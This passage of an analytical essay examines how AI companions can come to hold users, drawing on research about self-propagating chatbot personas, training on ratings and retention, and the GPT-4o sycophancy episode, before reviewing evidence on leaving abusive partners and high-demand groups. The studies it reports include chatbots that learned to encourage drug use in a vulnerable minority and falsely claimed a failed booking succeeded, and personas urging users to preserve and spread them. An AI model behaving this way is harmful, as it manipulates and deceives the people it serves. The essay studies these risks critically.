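Some people have come to believe that a character in their chatbot has woken up and needs their help to survive. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts to trace what happened to these people. Lopez calls the characters *Spiral Personas* because they constantly talk about spirals, which they treat as a symbol of consciousness and growth. Such cases barely existed before January 2025 and became common in April. They nearly always began with GPT-4o.

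In a typical case, someone announces on Reddit that their AI has "awakened", and the person and the persona begin posting together. The relationship often becomes romantic. The persona then encourages a project, such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. Many users share "seeds", short prompts that bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked.

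Users also make "spores", texts that describe a particular persona, so that they can revive it in a new conversation or on another company's model. The persona often suggests the move, and believing that it is alive gives users a reason to preserve it. Users who lose a model, as GPT-4o's users did, can use a spore to return to what they regard as the same character, so their access to the companion depends less on any one company.

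Lopez compares most of these relationships to parasitism, mainly because the personas reinforce false beliefs. But some seemed harmless or even helpful, and only a minority of users appeared psychotic. The comparison doesn't require the personas to have intentions, since parasites such as tapeworms have none.

Raymond Douglas, in *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the parasite is the pattern of text and ideas that gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom that appears when a model reads it. Similarly, a chain letter may have a kind author and a loving message, but the versions that spread are the ones that make people pass them on.

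If Lopez's comparison is about the persona, the persona's apparent kindness is some reassurance. But if Douglas is right, a persona could sincerely ask for friendship and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exhausting the people who help it. Even apparent suffering might be common among personas because it persuades people to preserve and copy them.

Douglas also predicts that harm depends on how the pattern spreads. A persona that depends on one long private relationship needs a user who can keep coming back, so patterns that spread this way should become less harmful. A pattern that spreads through public posts needs the user only long enough to post, so it can do more damage. Douglas expected distinct varieties to have appeared by late 2026 and said that finding one uniform pattern then would count against the theory.

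Public posts are a poor way to test this. Someone with a quiet, private companion may never mention it on Reddit, while someone in crisis may post every day, so a search would find more harm among people who post even if posting did not contribute to it. Lopez also selected accounts because they fitted a pattern, and often had to guess whether the person or the AI had written a post. Some people may have been playing a game. The posts are good evidence that users preserve personas and spread the prompts that produce them, but they can't show how many users do this or how many were harmed.

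### Which beliefs make people return?

A belief can protect access only if it changes what the person expects from staying or leaving. Someone's opinion of basic income barely affects whether they open a chatbot tomorrow. If they believe that the chatbot understands them better than their friends do, S looks higher and O looks lower. If they believe that it is conscious and will suffer without them, they would also feel guilty about leaving, which adds to C.

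People's beliefs about the relationship probably affect whether they return much more than their opinions on public questions do. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people turned to the AI because they felt understood, but they did not become more certain of their views. Eight weeks of political argument changed few opinions and made people slightly less willing to continue. Ordinary users' beliefs about the AI can also change. In the trial of relationship-seeking AI by Kirk and colleagues, a month of conversations shifted beliefs about AI consciousness.

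High-demand groups often combine the two kinds of belief. For example, a member may be taught that the world is ending and that only the group can save her. If she believes this, leaving seems dangerous. An AI companion could have a similar effect if it persuaded its user of a theory that nobody else accepted. The user would then have nobody else to discuss the theory with, and friends' scepticism would be a reason to go back to the companion.

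Shen and colleagues distinguish "epistemic rabbit holes" from addictive role-play and addictive companionship, which suggests that some heavy users return for ideas and answers rather than companionship. A belief that the AI is alive doesn't always benefit the company that runs it. One user in the chat histories told the chatbot that they would stop paying "the corporation that keeps you enslaved".

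A belief about a relationship with an AI can survive the discovery that the AI was wrong. In the logs Moore and colleagues collected, another user had accepted that the AI was "just an AI" and might have lied to them, but decided to stay, writing that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

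## How training and revenue can produce AI systems that hold their users

An AI companion can become hard to leave even if its developers only wanted people to like it. They might train it on users' ratings, which favours whatever people approve of in the moment, including flattery. They might instead train it on *retention*, the share of users who keep coming back. Or they might build several versions for ordinary reasons, test them on the public and keep the one people return to most. All three methods can favour a version that traps users, because none of them takes into account why people liked it or came back.

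### When more sessions beat better ones

Suppose a company compares two designs for an AI companion. Users of design A rate their satisfaction with each session at 0.8 out of 1 and have a 50% chance of returning after each one. Users of design B rate their satisfaction at only 0.6 but have a 90% chance of returning. A user of design A can expect 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 sessions, while a user of design B can expect 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Expected total satisfaction per user is therefore 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for A and 0.6 × 10 = 6 for B.

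| Sessions counted | Expected total for A | Expected total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 3.91 |
| All | 1.60 | 6.00 |

Training on single sessions favours A, but B scores higher once the company counts three sessions. B may be the better product. A language course can be less fun than a game, and people still come back because they are learning. But if satisfaction with B fell to 0.2 per session, its total would be 2, still more than A's. A design that worsens people's outside option, O, or raises their exit cost, C, can therefore score higher while the value of staying, S, falls.

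Even an AI trained only on single sessions could gain a hold on users, because the replies that please people may also bring them back. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received supportive replies trusted the AI more and said they were more likely to use it again. Kirk and colleagues found that short-term ratings overstate how much people will later approve of relationship-seeking AI.

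### Systems that change the people who judge them

A news site might score its recommendation system on how well it predicts readers' clicks. The system could then improve its score by predicting better or by changing the readers to make them easier to predict. Recommending inflammatory articles, for example, might drive away moderate readers and leave a more uniform audience. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive of this kind "hidden" if the system does not act on it. A system trained only on the current click is not rewarded for changing who reads the site next month.

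Krueger and colleagues found that a small change in training could expose a hidden incentive. They built a game in which a program cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. A program trained only on the current round's score should always defect, and with ordinary training methods it nearly always did. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many programs now cooperated, although each one's own training still counted only the current round.

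A company that trains a chatbot on single replies and then keeps the version with the best retention does something similar. Its selection is weaker, since it might compare five versions a few times a year, and the programs Krueger and colleagues tested were far simpler than a chatbot. But the same effect appeared in their simulated news service, where copying the best performers made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Rotating the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier moves, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the news service.

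*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when a system can change the standard by which a person judges things. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who hates them at first and scores them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores further ones at +100. Over three rounds the system's total score is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 if it leaves him alone. The system does best by converting him, even though he didn't want to be converted and every score he gave was sincere.

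A fixed reward function, meaning a scoring rule that never changes, doesn't prevent this. A rule that counts thumbs-up ratings can stay the same while the people giving the ratings change. The developer could instead record what Bob wants at the start and judge the system by that. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer asked, the system would score highest by keeping him one, and by drawing him back if he began to recover. Asking him again later wouldn't help, because by then he would want what the system had taught him to want.

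Even a rule based on someone's original wishes can reward a system for changing those wishes. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and it continues after he has become a poet and found that he hates it, because that is what he originally wanted. Similarly, a lonely person might ask an AI companion to be available every evening, and it could do so until they had no other plans.

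Rewarding a system for results further in the future gives slower kinds of influence time to work, but it also captures damage that a short-term score misses. Clickbait gets clicks today but loses trust later, which is one reason YouTube explored longer-term measures. A companion trained on a year of retention might therefore stop pleading with users who say goodbye, since pleading makes people say they would quit, but the training wouldn't discourage tactics that users didn't mind.

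Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such systems and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. One of their proposals requires that every version of the person, before and after any change, would prefer having the system to not having it. A companion's user would have to approve of it both when new to it and once attached. In some of their examples, including Bob's, only a system that does nothing meets this requirement.

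### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues reported the best-known early experiment on this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used small language models already trained to be safe as chatbots, and had other AI models play users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, they trained the chatbots to produce more of what the users liked. Some simulated users wanted to take drugs or steal, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbots were giving those replies. In another scenario, a chatbot that had failed to book a ticket began telling users that the booking had succeeded.

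Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who rewarded this to 2%. The chatbot still encouraged those users while behaving well with everyone else. So few users are enough because the chatbot gains approval by treating them differently. If 98 of 100 users approve only of cautious advice and two approve only of encouragement, a chatbot that is cautious with everyone earns 98 approvals, but one that can tell the users apart earns all 100.

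The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the changes.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce a model that identifies and exploits a vulnerable minority of users. It didn't test whether such a model would keep users coming back, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and the simulated users could not return another day.

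### Training on real users

Meta has since tried training its Meta AI chatbot on the reactions of real users, who can put a heart on a reply and do so for about one in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

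The version trained most heavily to earn hearts received 28% more of them, about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

But this training also made the chatbot do less to keep people talking. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training raised the share of replies containing the word from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye to people who had only just greeted it. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on ratings therefore encourages whatever accompanies a good rating, which may be flattery or a polite farewell. Whether it produces a companion that is hard to leave depends on when and why users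 give good ratings.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

Ratings can also reward conversations that leave people worse off. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. It used an automated tool to find conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's or lead them to act against their own values. The most common kind of severe case, involving false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

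The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had written that they later regretted. This contrast is partly built in, because the tool used regret as one sign of such cases. Still, it suggests that a company can learn from ratings about harm that users notice, but not about a false belief that they still hold.

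People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same person would have rated a less disempowering reply. They also studied conversations one at a time, so they couldn't tell how often people returned. Some conversations nevertheless resemble self-reinforcing influence. Users who relied heavily on Claude worried about message limits, and some kept coming back after saying they would manage alone. Most of these users had some support from other people, but about a quarter appeared to have none they could use.

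Companies usually train on raw ratings only indirectly. They often train a *preference model* to predict which of several replies people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 replies to each and selected the reply the model scored highest. The selected replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. Using the model therefore didn't make disempowering replies less common, though it also didn't favour them, as raw ratings appeared to do.

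### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

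OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It trusted the users' response and later said this was "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article. Engineers had made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it anyway.

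If these employees are right, HH was trained on ratings and selected because users were more likely to return to it. The episode is weaker evidence that flattery made them return, because the update also changed the model's memory and was meant to improve its intelligence. HH was also in public use for only a few days, which is too short to show whether people would have found it hard to give up.

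The withdrawal was also incomplete, because OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, which Sam Altman's remarks suggest was too sycophantic as well. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A company chooses between whole versions, so an undesirable trait can remain because it comes with a useful one.

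### Do companies train companions on retention?

At least one companion company has openly optimized its chatbot to keep people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Chai trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation after a given reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the app showed the one predicted most likely to keep the user talking. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. The 30% is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from 10% of new users to 13%.

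The method did not distinguish between replies that people enjoyed and replies they felt obliged to answer. When De Freitas and colleagues later tested companions' goodbyes, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps where they found any, even though its training method would suggest a high rate. Chai may have changed its system in the meantime, but the result is a reason not to infer how a company trains its companions from how they say goodbye.

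*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar but larger effort at Meta. The company improved its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 generations, using models that estimated how replies would affect engagement. In week-long trials, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, one of them by 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. The chatbots also went from following instructions 59% of the time to 85%, so people may have used them more because they worked better. The trials were also too short to show whether anyone was finding it harder to stop using the chatbots.

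OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent, but does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits show this only if people come back because ChatGPT benefits them. Two months later, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Neither the public statement nor the memo shows that OpenAI trained a model directly on retention.

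Training a chatbot directly on retention is difficult because a user who comes back on Thursday may be responding to any of Monday's 50 replies, or may just have a free evening. Han and colleagues say that retention is much harder to predict from a model's replies than heart reactions are, which is why companies use quicker signals that correlate with retention. It is well established that some companies train chatbots on engagement and that some track whether users return. The claim that Replika, Character.AI and many smaller apps train their companions on retention rests mostly on how the companions behave and how the companies make money. A companion might plead with a user to stay because of such training, but it might also be imitating romantic fiction or following a character description that a user wrote.

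### What pushes companies the other way

Companies also have reasons to limit how strongly their products hold users. Users can leave an irritating companion, and the worst publicity can force a change within days. In April 2025, people mocked ChatGPT for saying that a café serving soggy cereal had potential, and OpenAI acted that weekend. But flattery is easier to spot in a screenshot than a user's slow loss of friends. Complaints can also push companies to encourage more attachment. After users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o and later offered a choice of friendlier personalities.

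Lawsuits are a stronger deterrent in the most serious cases. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death claims. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and said it was working to improve them. Someone who has drifted away from friends over two years would find it much harder to prove what the companion had done, because they have nothing as definite as a death to bring to court.

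How a company charges affects what it gains from keeping people. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each hour of conversation costs the company 50 cents. Someone who chats for 10 hours a month brings in $15 after these costs, and someone who chats for 30 hours brings in only $5. The company has no reason to lengthen the conversations, but it still gains from every extra month of subscription. It earns the most from customers who hardly use the companion but can't bear to cancel. An app that sells messages or shows advertisements, by contrast, earns more the longer people talk.

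OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' because people who benefit from ChatGPT will subscribe for a long time. That is true of people who stay because S is high, but a company's accounts don't distinguish them from people like the teenager who kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable.

A few users' strong attachment may still be worth little to a large company. OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-4o despite protests from its remaining users. A small companion app that depends on its most devoted subscribers would have much more to lose by making itself easier to leave.

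## What helped people leave groups and abusive partners

Someone who wants to leave a violent partner may need a flat, a lawyer, a friend with a car or a clearer idea of how much danger she is in. In the model of staying, such help improves the outside option, O, lowers the exit cost, C, or corrects her estimate of either. Researchers have tested several kinds of help with abused women, some in randomized trials. The evidence on high-demand groups comes mainly from surveys of people who have already left, so it is much harder to say what helped.

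### Ten weeks with an advocate

A woman who reaches a shelter may go back to her abusive partner if she can't find a home or an income. Sullivan and Bybee (1999), in *Reducing violence using community-based advocacy for women with abusive partners*, randomly assigned 278 women either to work with an advocate for ten weeks after a shelter stay or to receive no such help. The advocates worked one to one, helping the women get what they needed from local services to reduce the risk of further violence. According to *Using Longitudinal Data to Understand the Trajectory of Intimate Violence Over Time*, the advocates were female undergraduates taking a two-semester course in community psychology.

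Over the next two years, the women with advocates had more social support, found it easier to get help from services and experienced less violence. More than twice as many of them went the whole two years without violence. On average, 95% of the women took part in each round of interviews, so missing answers are unlikely to explain the difference.

Even so, most of the women with advocates probably experienced further violence. *Advocacy interventions to help women who experience intimate partner abuse*, a 2015 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical research, covers 13 trials with 2,141 women. It reports that intensive advocacy after a shelter stay reduced the odds of severe physical abuse at two years by 61%, and that about one woman in eight benefited. If this is the same result as the doubling that Sullivan and Bybee reported, about 10% of the women without an advocate and 23% of those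 with one escaped further violence.

A later analysis of the trial suggests that women with advocates first gained social support and better access to services, and that these gains accounted for the later fall in violence. We would expect this if having better alternatives to the relationship protects women. But the researchers randomly assigned only the advocates, so something else could explain the link between social support and less violence. For example, a woman whose partner had moved away might have found it easier both to make friends and to avoid violence.

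In an earlier trial of this kind of advocacy, with 141 women, 40% of those with advocates and 51% of the others experienced further physical violence, according to *A systematic review of intimate partner violence interventions*. The difference was not statistically significant, but a trial of that size would miss a true difference of 11 percentage points about three times in four, so the result does not contradict the larger trial.

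The Cochrane reviewers are cautious about the evidence as a whole. Intensive advocacy reduced severe abuse after two years but not after one or three, so the two-year result could partly be chance. They found no clear evidence that intensive advocacy reduced sexual or emotional abuse. Shorter programmes of up to 12 hours, which women usually received in clinics, made no difference to physical abuse after a year in three trials combined.

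### Paying for a deposit or a car repair

In *Domestic Violence Housing First Model and Association With Survivors’ Housing Stability, Safety*, Sullivan, Simmons and colleagues (2023) studied a programme that combined advocacy with financial help. Advocates helped people look for a home at their own pace, and the agency could pay expenses that kept them from getting one, such as rent, moving costs or a car repair. A grant could let a woman move at once instead of spending months saving for a deposit.

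The study followed 344 people, nearly all of them women, who had sought help from five domestic violence organisations in Washington State and were homeless or in unstable housing. Over two years, the 219 people in the programme had steadier housing than the 125 who received ordinary services such as counselling and support groups. The adjusted difference was 0.78 points on a seven-point scale of housing instability. People in the programme also experienced slightly less abuse (a difference of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 5) and had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety.

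Who received the programme depended on things like staff turnover and the agency's budget, not random assignment. The researchers compared the two groups on 72 characteristics and adjusted for the 13 that differed, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured. For example, an advocate might have spent the money on the people who seemed most likely to keep a tenancy.

Abuse fell sharply in both groups. The average score for the whole sample fell from 1.70 to 0.28 over two years, and the group with ordinary services finished at 0.35. People tend to ask for help when things are at their worst, so some improvement would follow even if the help did nothing. This is a reason to be wary when *Effectiveness of UK-based support interventions and services aimed at adults*, a review of British services, reports that 58.7% of people who received advocacy said the abuse had stopped. The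 review included studies with no comparison group, and the percentage alone can't show how many would have said the same without an advocate.

### Online help with the decision

Many abused women never meet an advocate, but a website can reach some of them privately and at any hour. *Efficacy of a Web-Based Safety Decision Aid for Women* (Koziol-McLain, Vandal and colleagues, 2018) cites a New Zealand survey in which 69% of women physically or sexually abused by a partner had never told any official service.

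In the decision aid that researchers tested in the United States and New Zealand, a woman first compares her priorities two at a time by moving a slider towards whichever matters more. If she considers safety twice as important as money, and money three times as important as privacy, the program gives them weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. Next, she answers questions about her partner and receives a score for her risk of severe or lethal violence. The program then uses her priorities and her score to suggest a safety plan and places to get help.

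In *The Longitudinal Impact of an Internet Safety Decision Aid for Abused Women*, Glass and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 720 American women in abusive relationships to use either an online safety decision aid or a website with standard safety information. A year later, 63% of the women with the decision aid had left their partner, compared with 53% of the others.

The two trial groups did not differ significantly in violence, depression or post-traumatic stress. Psychological abuse fell more among the women who left than among those who stayed (11.7 points against 7.5), but the aid changed whether a woman left in only about one case in ten. If leaving reduced abuse by an extra 4.2 points, the average difference between the trial groups would be just 0.42 points, which a trial of this size could easily miss. The effect of leaving may also have been smaller than 4.2 points, because the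 women who left had been in more danger to begin with and their scores had further to fall.

After a single use, the aid made women feel less torn about what to do, but Koziol-McLain and colleagues report that this advantage had disappeared six months later. Perhaps a short period of clarity is enough for someone to start making plans, or perhaps the risk score persuaded women who had been underestimating the danger. The trial tested the aid as a whole, so it can't separate the effects of individual parts.

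In New Zealand, Koziol-McLain and colleagues repeated the experiment with 412 women, half of whom were unsure about the future of their relationship. They reported results for violence and mental health but not for whether the women left. After a year, women with the decision aid scored 2.5 points lower than the other women on a violence scale whose lowest possible score is 46, but the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 8 points lower to 3 points higher. Depression was also about the same in both groups.

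Among the 113 Māori women in the trial, however, the decision aid reduced the violence score by about 12 points. The researchers had planned to examine Māori women separately, which makes the result more credible than an unplanned finding, but the estimate is very imprecise. They suggest that Māori women may avoid ordinary services because of racism, or may have come to see violence as normal and so benefit more from an independent assessment of their risk. Testing these explanations would take another trial.

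Both trials compared the decision aid with a website that also gave safety advice. In New Zealand, every woman answered detailed questions about her partner's violence before seeing either website, which may have made the women in the comparison group think harder about their situation. The trials therefore show what personalised advice adds, and may underestimate how much it would help someone who would otherwise get no help.

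### Divorce without a spouse's consent

From 1969, many American states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent or proof of fault. Before this, a woman could walk out, but if her husband refused a divorce and she couldn't prove he was at fault, she could not remarry or claim a share of the couple's property. The reform reduced what she lost by leaving and improved her life afterwards.

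Letting women divorce without their husbands' consent could also help those who stayed, as Hirschman's argument suggests. Suppose keeping the marriage is worth 10 to a husband and ending it is worth 6 to his wife. If she needs his consent to divorce, she can't offer him enough to get it. If she doesn't, he has to make staying worth at least 6 more to her, which he is willing to do because he would lose 10 if she left. They stay married either way, but she is better off when she can leave without his consent.

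*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) compared states that changed their laws with states that didn't, using surveys that asked couples in 1976 and 1985 about violence in the past year. The share of couples in which the husband had been violent fell by 1.7 percentage points in the states that changed their laws and rose by 2.5 points in the others. About 12% of husbands had been violent, so the 4.2-point difference is a reduction of around a third.

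Extra divorces alone can't easily explain such a large fall. Stevenson and Wolfers estimate that the reforms reduced the number of married people by only 1% or 2% over a decade. If 12 of 100 couples were violent and the reform led two of those 12 to divorce, 10 of the remaining 98 would be violent, or about 10%. That is a fall of less than 2 points, whereas the surveys suggest a fall of about 4. If the estimate is right, violence must also have decreased within marriages that continued. The surveys covered only couples who were still together, so they can't show this directly.

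The timing of the surveys is a serious weakness. By 1976, 31 states had already changed their laws, so the first survey came too late to be a proper baseline. Only 11 states were available for comparison, and other things may have changed in those states between the surveys.

Stevenson and Wolfers also found that suicide among women fell by about 8% on average over the 20 years after reform, and that the number of women murdered by their partners fell by about 10%. They acknowledge that these murders may already have been falling before the laws changed.

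*Revisiting Unilateral Divorce, Health, and Crime* (Assamidanov, Khalid and Stockham, 2022), a reanalysis, casts more doubt on these last two results. It points out that the original method partly compares states that had just changed their laws with states that had changed them earlier. This comparison is misleading if a reform takes years to have its full effect. Suppose a reform lowers a state's suicide rate by one point every year. If one state reforms in 1970 and another in 1980, the average rate falls by 10 points between the two decades in the first state but by only 5 in the second. Compared with the first state, the second appears to have had a rise of 5 points. In other cases the error can exaggerate the benefit.

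Assamidanov and colleagues used newer methods that avoid such comparisons and found no significant effect on murders of women by their partners. After adjusting for other differences between states, they estimated that suicide among women fell by 7%, which was also not significant. These figures don't establish their conclusion that the laws did not benefit women overall. The 7% fall is close to the original estimate of 8%, and the main difference is that it is less certain. They reproduced the result for domestic violence using the original method but did not test it with the newer ones.

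### Prosecutions that a victim cannot withdraw

A woman who calls the police after an assault may ask the prosecutor to drop the case a few weeks later. In American studies from the 1970s and 1980s, between 50% and 90% of women who had pressed charges later asked to drop them. Under a *no-drop policy*, the prosecutor continues the case even if she asks to drop it. Among 50 of the largest American cities, only Omaha had such a policy in 1976, but 44 did by 1996.

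In *Love, hate and murder*, Aizer and Dal Bó (2009) suggest why some women might want a no-drop policy. Just after an assault, a woman is afraid and values the relationship little. As the fear fades, loneliness and affection return. If she knows from experience that she will change her mind, she may see no point in reporting him. A no-drop policy lets her make a decision that she can't undo later.

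The same policy could deter a woman who wants the police to stop an assault but doesn't want her partner convicted. The following table gives invented values for two women, each of whom would lose 2 in risk and trouble by calling the police. The first woman values a conviction at 5 but thinks there is an 80% chance that she will withdraw if she can. The second values stopping tonight's assault at 3 but would lose 4 from a prosecution, perhaps because her partner pays the rent.

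| | Wants a conviction | Wants only to stop the assault |
|---|---|---|
| She can withdraw | 0.2 × 5 − 2 = −1, so she doesn't call | 3 − 2 = 1, so she calls |
| She cannot withdraw | 5 − 2 = 3, so she calls | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3, so she doesn't call |

Whether reports rise or fall depends on how many women start reporting and how many stop. In large Californian counties between 1990 and 2000, Aizer and Dal Bó found that no-drop policies increased emergency calls about domestic violence by 14%, and arrests by 14% to 24% depending on what they adjusted for. The result for calls was only marginally significant, and only three counties introduced a policy during the period. The increase suggests that more women began to call than stopped, but we can't tell from the total how many stopped.

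Aizer and Dal Bó also examined killings in 49 large cities between 1976 and 1996. After a city introduced a no-drop policy, the number of men killed by their partners fell by 15% to 22%. Many such men had a record of violence. The researchers suggest that some women had killed because they saw no other way to end the relationship for good, and that prosecution gave them a less terrible way to do so. The fall was larger among men aged 35 and over, which fits the idea that women learn over time how hard it is to stay away.

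A no-drop policy might also change how a man behaves before the trial. If the case will go ahead even if his partner wants it dropped, he gains less by threatening or pleading with her, as the men in the recorded jail calls did, although he may still hope that she will refuse to testify.

There is no clear evidence that the policies made women safer. The number of women admitted to hospital after an assault did not change significantly. The policies were estimated to reduce the number of women killed by their partners by about 12%, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The hospital figures included assaults by strangers and left out injuries that didn't require admission.

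The main objection to no-drop policies is that they take a decision away from someone whose partner has already taken away many others. A woman may know things that a prosecutor doesn't, such as which threats her partner is likely to carry out, or that the family will lose its home if he goes to prison. She also has to live with the result if the case fails. Supporters reply that her partner may have pressured her to withdraw. One woman whom Aizer and Dal Bó quote had taken back her story but was later relieved that the prosecutor ignored her: "In the long run, I am so glad. He got punished."

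Both kinds of women exist, and a prosecutor who hears only that a victim wants to stop can't easily tell them apart. A possible compromise is to let each woman choose, when she makes her report, whether she can later withdraw it. Women who expect to waver could then bind themselves without forcing the same choice on everyone. But a man could demand that his partner always keep the option to withdraw.

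### The coercive control offence in England and Wales

When England and Wales made coercive control a crime in 2015, the offence applied to a former partner only if the couple still lived together. Burdett explains that the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 removed this requirement. The change matters because control often continues after separation, as it did for Ana.

Conviction rates have nevertheless remained low. To find out why the offence is so hard to prove, Burdett interviewed ten survivors, the parent of a 12-year-old survivor and nine professionals who worked with victims or perpetrators. Police can photograph a bruise, but have much more trouble showing that a woman stopped seeing her friends because she feared a week of insults. Burdett also found that abusers could use services meant for victims as another means of control.

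Despite low conviction rates, the law may deter some people, or help a victim and her friends recognise what is happening. But interviews with a few people can't show whether the offence has made it easier to leave, and there is no obvious comparison group because the law changed throughout England and Wales at once.

The offence doesn't cover the leader of a high-demand group who controls an unrelated follower in the same way, unless the two are or have been a couple.

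### Walking away, exit counselling and deprogramming

Some people leave high-demand groups without professional help. Others talk to an exit counsellor, who gives them information about the group and discusses it with them. They are free to end the conversation, whereas deprogrammers used force.

Surveys of former members suggest that people most often leave by walking away, as they did in the sample from 101 groups described earlier. People in that sample rated several possible reasons for leaving on a scale where 1 meant very important and 2 meant important.

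| Reason for leaving | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Realising that the group was manipulating them | 1.59 |
| A disillusioning experience with the leader | 1.65 |
| Feeling abused or exploited | 1.73 |
| Spending time away from the group | 1.98 |

In another survey, most people had also walked away, often after a period of reflection. They had noticed deceit, or contradictions between what the group preached and what it did. These answers suggest that doubts often begin with something members see for themselves. But people who have since read a lot about manipulation may give those observations more weight than they did at the time.

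The surveys can't show that counselling is unnecessary, or that it works less well than leaving alone. Suppose a group has 1,000 members and families arrange counselling for the 100 most deeply involved. Counselling raises the number of them who leave from 20 to 50. Of the other 900 members, 540 leave without counselling. A survey of all 590 former members would find that more than nine in ten had left without counselling, even though it more than doubled the chance of leaving for those who received it.

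The same problem makes it hard to say which method leaves people in better health. Families are more likely to call in a counsellor when the group is especially harmful or the member is already in distress. Counselled former members may therefore feel worse later than those who walked away because of what the group did to them, or better because their families were willing and able to help.

Forcible deprogramming is even harder to judge from former members, because the survey would leave out anyone who escaped from a deprogrammer, returned to the group and stopped speaking to their parents. Its apparent successes are also doubtful, since most converts to the Unification Church soon left anyway, and a deprogrammer could have changed nobody's mind and still seen most recruits leave.

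Forcible deprogramming should be rejected for strong reasons, even without good figures on how often it worked. Holding an adult prisoner to change their religion is a grave violation of their freedom. It also confirms what many groups teach about hostile outsiders, and a member who escapes the deprogrammers may no longer trust the relatives they would need if they later had doubts. Exit counselling avoids these harms, although these surveys don't show how much it adds to what a patient friend could do.

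### What relatives can do

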